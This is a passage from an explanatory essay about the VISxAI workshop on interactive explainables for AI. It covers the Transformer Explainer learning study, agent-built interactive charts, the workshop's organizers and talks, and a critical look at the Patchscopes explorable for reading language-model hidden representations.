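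One of its controls is temperature, which people often describe as a creativity setting. The model gives each candidate word a score, divides the scores by the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities. If only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Someone who moves the slider can see that a higher temperature simply makes unlikely words more likely.

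In a first study, 145 people tried both the page and a static blog post, and 74% preferred the page, though this doesn't show that they learned more from it. For the version they presented at the CHI conference in April 2026, Cho and colleagues ran a stricter experiment. They recruited people online who knew little about generative AI and wanted to learn, and randomly assigned them to Transformer Explainer, a well-known blog post or a popular video series. The researchers trimmed the blog post and videos to the subject all three shared. Participants could study for up to 45 minutes, then took a quiz of seven multiple-choice questions without the material in front of them. Ninety people remained in the analysis, 30 in each group.

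The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly (154 of 210), significantly more than either of the other groups. They also rated the experience higher than both other groups did. They felt they understood more than the blog readers did, but about as much as the video group, which scored lower on the test. This is good evidence that readers' sense of having understood can't replace a test, and most earlier studies in this area measured only that sense.

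The p values for the quiz, 0.021 against each alternative, come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them to about 0.04, still below the usual limit of 0.05, but would raise those for the ratings of overall experience from 0.026 and 0.033 to slightly above that limit. The evidence for learning is therefore a little stronger than the evidence for enjoyment, though neither is overwhelming.

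The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of interaction. Transformer Explainer includes diagrams and a guided text in 20 steps, and participants rated the guided text as its most helpful feature. A static page with the same diagrams and text might have taught them nearly as well. There are two hints that interaction helped. In written comments, 26 of the 30 people in the group named it as one of the most helpful features. The group also did worse on the one part of the network that had no interactive graphics of its own, although that part may be harder.

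A bigger problem for the commentary's case is that the experiment's participants studied for longer than many readers do. Cho and colleagues paid their participants and excluded 38 of 128 for spending five minutes or less in focused study, rushing the quiz, or failing simple questions about the material. In the 2019 study, the median desktop reader of each article stayed for less than two minutes, too short a time to meet Cho and colleagues' criteria. The experiment supports giving such a page to a class, where students have a reason to work through it, and several universities do use Transformer Explainer in courses. It provides little evidence about what people learn when they find the page through social media. The tool has had over 490,000 users, but nobody has tested what they learned. The researchers also did not test whether participants remembered anything weeks later.

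### AI agents as authors

Cho and colleagues spent more than a year developing Transformer Explainer, so their success doesn't answer the objection that interactive articles take too much work to make. AI agents may reduce that work. In October 2026, Chenglong Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced *Flint-interactive*, a language in which agents can create interactive charts. Readers can click on a chart, filter the data, highlight related content and explore beyond the author's initial view.

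This removes much of the programming work, at least for charts. An author no longer needs to be a web developer to offer details on demand, the type of interaction that participants liked in the bird study. But explaining a neural network takes more than a chart with filters, and the author still has to find out where beginners get lost. Cho and colleagues added their guided text only after people in the first study had trouble getting started, and it became the most popular feature. An agent can write such a text in minutes, but someone has to notice that readers need it. A wrong simulation can also be as persuasive as a correct one, so someone has to check the graphic for errors.

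The other objections mostly remain. Making articles easier to produce doesn't earn their authors more credit from universities, and the code still goes out of date. Agents could help with accessibility by producing captions and alternative versions, if authors ask for them. People reading on phones may still ignore the controls.

Tools that make interactive articles easier to write could do the most good by improving the thin evidence that such articles teach. No study described here compared an interactive article with a static version that had the same text and diagrams. Making both versions used to take extra work, but Fidyll can already produce them from one file, and Conlen proposed extending Idyll to assign each visitor to one version at random. With a short quiz at the end and another a few weeks later, an ordinary VISxAI submission could test whether its interactive features help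 readers learn.

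## New organizers, language models and the workshop's influence (2022–2026)

Angie Boggust of MIT and Zijie Jay Wang of Georgia Tech, both doctoral students, joined the organizers for the 2022 edition in Oklahoma City. Wang was the first author of *CNN Explainer*. Alex Bäuerle and Ian Johnson joined in 2023, and Catherine Yeh of Harvard joined in 2025.

The founders gradually handed over the running of the workshop. VISxAI (2022) still lists El-Assady, Perer and Strobelt with Hohman. The list in VISxAI (2023) no longer includes Chau and Viégas, and its alphabetical order restarts at El-Assady, Perer and Strobelt. VISxAI's *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2024) puts those three on a separate steering committee, leaving Hohman as the only member of the 2019 team still listed as an organizer. The division was not strict, since IEEE VIS named El-Assady and Strobelt among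 the session chairs in 2025 and listed both as organizers in 2026.

Hohman's CV lists four of the five newcomers among the people he mentored at Apple.

| Person | First edition as organizer | Mentored by Hohman at Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Angie Boggust | October 2022 | Summer 2023 and summer 2025 |
| Zijie Jay Wang | October 2022 | Summer 2022 |
| Alex Bäuerle | October 2023 | Spring and summer 2021 |
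| Ian Johnson | October 2023 | Not listed |
| Catherine Yeh | November 2025 | Summer 2024 |

Boggust was an organizer before she worked at Apple, and Wang's internship was in the same summer as the 2022 submission deadline. Bäuerle presented at the workshop in 2020, before his time at Apple, and Yeh reviewed for it in 2024. Jochen Görtler, first author of the 2018 winning article, also later interned at Apple under Hohman. The workshop and Hohman's group at Apple attracted some of the same people, but no known source records who invited whom.

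The talks came from a slightly wider group of people than in 2018. Organizers or steering committee members co-wrote three of the ten talks in 2023, but only one of twelve in 2024 and one of nine in 2025. Hohman had no talk of his own in these years.

### From clustering to the inside of generative models

Most of the eight talks in 2022 taught general ideas or methods. Yi Zhe Ang explained k-means clustering, which groups data points around centers that move until they settle. Other talks covered causal inference and poisoning attacks, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. Two talks involved language models, one about gender bias and one about a map of Wikipedia made with BERT.

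At the 2025 workshop in Vienna, five of the nine talks were about how language models or image generators work inside. Two dealt with in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining. Another, "ESCAPE", explained the image generator Stable Diffusion using cross-attention maps, which show which parts of a picture each word of the prompt affects. The workshop had also begun to cover biology, with an illustrated guide to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in 2024 and one to the DNA model Evo 2 in 2025.

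The change was gradual. Vig had explained attention in BERT in 2019, and the 2025 program still included LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for explaining single predictions. The organizers also changed their examples in VISxAI's *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2025), replacing an article on the theory of learning from examples with one about the hidden layers of a language model.

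### What the Patchscopes explorable shows

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden representation. People can't read these numbers directly. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Patchscopes, a family of methods that use a language model to turn the numbers into words. An unofficial copy of the VISxAI site lists the article among the 2024 award winners.

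Their main example is the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". They run it through a model with 40 layers and save the numbers for the last token, "Wales", at every layer. Then they give the same model a second text, the inspection prompt. It contains a few names with short descriptions, such as Leonardo DiCaprio and "American actor", and ends with the placeholder "x". During this run, they replace the numbers for "x" at the first layer with the numbers saved for "Wales" at one layer, and the model then writes a description. They repeat this for every layer, and another language model scores how closely each description matches Wikipedia's.

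Only one token's list of numbers from one layer is copied between the two runs. The inspection prompt doesn't mention Diana, so a correct description of her has to depend on those numbers.

Hussein and colleagues found that names usually become identifiable in the first half of the layers, and that the model seems to process the words of a name from last to first. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Patchscopes*, the conference paper behind the method. When they copied the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers, the descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and only then to Alexander.

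Readers can choose other people, countries and television shows and watch the description change from layer to layer. In a figure about Spain, they select the layer to copy from and see whether the model can complete a prompt about the country's largest city. Another figure lets them pick a task and compare Patchscopes with probing, in which researchers train a classifier to predict a fact from the hidden representation. Patchscopes did better in early layers on seven of eight tasks, and probing did better in some later layers on four. However, Hussein and colleagues scored Patchscopes generously, allowing many attempts at each question by counting an answer as correct if it appeared early in the output for any layer they copied into.

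In the Spain example, the second run can produce "Madrid" even if the copied numbers identify only the country, because the model's remaining layers can supply the city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can recover the fact from the numbers with the help of later computation, but not that the numbers already contained it.

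This affects the Diana example too. Copying the numbers into the first layer lets the model process them through all 40 layers again. If the numbers for "Wales" held only "Diana", "princess" and "Wales" as separate pieces of information, the second run, rather than the first, might combine them into the right person. Comparing layers is still informative because the model and the inspection prompt stay the same, so a change in the description must come from the copied numbers. The comparison shows the layer at which the numbers become sufficient to identify her, but the first run may not have combined the information until later.

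*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such methods reveal beyond the input text. It compared Patchscopes with a simple alternative in which the model is given the original text and the question, without copying any activations. The table shows the share of correct answers for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

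| Question | Patchscopes | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 31% | 82% |
| A food's country of origin | 21% | 58% |
| An athlete's position | 41% | 59% |
| An athlete's sport | 73% | 76% |
| The company behind a product | 32% | 67% |
| A star's constellation | 28% | 43% |

Text alone did better on every question, although the difference for an athlete's sport was not statistically significant. Patchscopes can still be useful despite its low scores, because its purpose is to find out what a hidden representation contains, not to look up facts. But the comparison shows that a model can answer these questions without access to another run's internals, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the method has uncovered something hidden. Readers could have seen this if the Spain figure had included the same text-only comparison.

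Li and colleagues also found that when the describing model encoded facts that the model under study did not, it often used those facts to fill in answers. This is less of a concern in the explorable's examples, where one model does both jobs, than when a larger model describes a smaller one, a use that Hussein and colleagues recommend exploring.

The last case study provides a different kind of evidence because it changes what the model does. A model may fail to name the largest city in sushi's country of origin even if it can answer "Where does sushi come from?" and "What is Japan's largest city?" separately. Hussein and colleagues copy the numbers from the end of the question to an earlier position in it, and the model continues from there. A grid lets the reader try different pairs of layers and compare the new and original answers. In the paper's test of such questions, copying the numbers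 raised accuracy from about 20% to 50%, compared with 36% when the model reasoned step by step. The copied numbers must therefore contain something the model can use but had not used in time. Someone has to know the structure of the question to choose the positions, and Hussein and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

The explorable introduces the method well, but it only partly answers the question in its title, because a description of Diana shows what a list of numbers is about without explaining how the model computed it.

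### The keynotes and the ninth edition

Johnson, then at the notebook company Observable, gave the 2022 keynote, "Towards a Pattern Language for Visualizing AI", a year before he became an organizer. A pattern language is a catalog of recurring design problems and solutions that have worked. Johnson thought machine learning practitioners and visualization developers could build on their shared familiarity with data, though he wrote in his abstract that visualizing models can look like a whole new discipline to learn. He drew his patterns from Distill, Observable and four years of VISxAI articles. Such a catalog could give authors the design advice that Idyll lacks.

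In his keynote at the 2023 workshop, which was free and online, Conlen objected to treating interactive essays and computational notebooks as the same thing. The workshop's calls had offered them side by side since 2018. Conlen argued that the two have different goals and constraints, and that essays could abandon the notebook's linear order by borrowing from film, game design and experimental literature. However, a nonlinear essay needs readers to make choices, and his own reading logs give reason for caution about whether they will.

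The 2024 speakers focused more on control over AI than on article design. David Bau, who studies how to edit the knowledge inside trained models, argued that systems deployed in an unpredictable world need to be understandable and controllable to be resilient. He also planned to discuss how large-scale AI concentrates power, and what infrastructure would let more people take part. Adam Pearce, a co-author of several Google explainers, asked why people still use mostly text to work with AI when a good graphic can convey much more at once. His question goes beyond the workshop's original aim of explaining models, because a graphic used to operate a model can't be finished and published like an explanation and has to keep updating as the model's behavior changes.

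The organizers gave most of the 2025 edition to discussion. They fitted all nine talks into 80 minutes and followed them with a session in which participants chose the topics. Strobelt, Perer and El-Assady then discussed how visualization and machine learning had changed since 2018. Martin Wattenberg, who had co-written a 2023 VISxAI article on memorization with Pearce, gave the closing keynote, for which the program lists no title. IEEE VIS did not record its workshops that year, so there is little public record of the keynote or the discussion before it.

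IEEE VIS scheduled the ninth edition for the afternoon of November 9, 2026, in Boston. The organizers planned to combine explainables with breakout sessions and live demos. IEEE VIS's *Invited Speakers and Panelists at VIS 2026 Workshops* (2026) lists Leland McInnes of the Tutte Institute as keynote speaker, with a talk titled "The Challenges of Visualizing Very High Dimensional Data". The conference's listings don't name the accepted explainables or any award winners.

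McInnes was an apt choice because he built UMAP. Conlen and Hohman had taught it in 2018, Li and Scheidegger had based their tour of image classifiers on it, and the 2022 map of Wikipedia also used it. All of these depend on flattening data with many dimensions. Posit's *Smuggled Gold and Untrustworthy Intuition*, which introduces a podcast interview with McInnes, credits him with building UMAP and warns that nobody's intuition works well with such data.

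### The claim of impact beyond academia

In their 2026 description, the organizers write that explainables have served as educational resources and "have had an impact beyond the academic community", but they give no examples or figures. Explainables with readers outside universities are easy to find, but it is harder to show that the workshop helped them reach those readers, because authors often bring existing articles to it.

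An article's style is poor evidence of the workshop's influence. Distill and TensorFlow Playground were both older than VISxAI, and the founders pointed to work from both as examples in 2018. A company that publishes an interactive article on neural networks may have learned the form from either of them without hearing of the workshop. The title "GFlowNet Playground", from the 2025 program, still recalls TensorFlow Playground.

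A Google team made the Patchscopes explorable to explain Google's own research. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) had announced the method in April in *Patchscopes*, a post on the company's blog. The explorable followed in July, three months before the workshop, as part of a Google series. Google Research's *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Own Thinking?* describes it as meant "for an external audience" and does not mention VISxAI. The team may have had the workshop in mind, since the original submission deadline was July 30, but Google had its own reasons to publish. Viégas, whom Hussein and colleagues thank for her help, co-founded VISxAI while at Google, so Google's influence on the workshop is at least as clear as the reverse.

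The 2023 program included Jared Wilber's "Neural Networks: A Visual Introduction". VISxAI gave Wilber an audience of specialists, and he returned in 2025 with the guide to Evo 2. His 2023 essay belongs to MLU-Explain, a series of visual essays from Amazon's Machine Learning University that had published other essays before that year's workshop. Transformer Explainer also went online before it appeared at the workshop, a year ahead of its presentation in Vienna.

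Hohman is the link between the workshop and Apple. Under "Interactive Articles", his CV lists 28 Apple research articles from 2021 to 2025, beginning a few months after he joined the company. Their subjects include Siri's voice trigger, speech recognition for people who stutter, and running transformers on Apple's chips. The CV does not specify his part in each article or connect any of them with VISxAI, and none appears on the workshop's programs from 2022 to 2025. Most present Apple's own methods and products, while a typical explainable teaches a technique that anyone might use. The articles are evidence that a large company finds the format useful, and probably that Hohman brought his interest in it to Apple.

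Hohman's CV lists a 2023 visual explanation of menstrual cycle length, based on an Apple health study, that he published with Samantha Robertson and Halden Lin. Robertson had been one of his interns. Lin had co-written an article on the carbon footprint of digital media for the second issue of Hohman's magazine, the Parametric Press, in 2020. The collaboration is more likely to have come from the magazine than from the workshop.

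*The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* supports the organizers' claim better. Hohman's CV dates it to July 2018, the month of the first VISxAI deadline, so he and Conlen probably finished it for the workshop. It then reached practicing data scientists, though its recorded audience was less than one percent the size of Transformer Explainer's.
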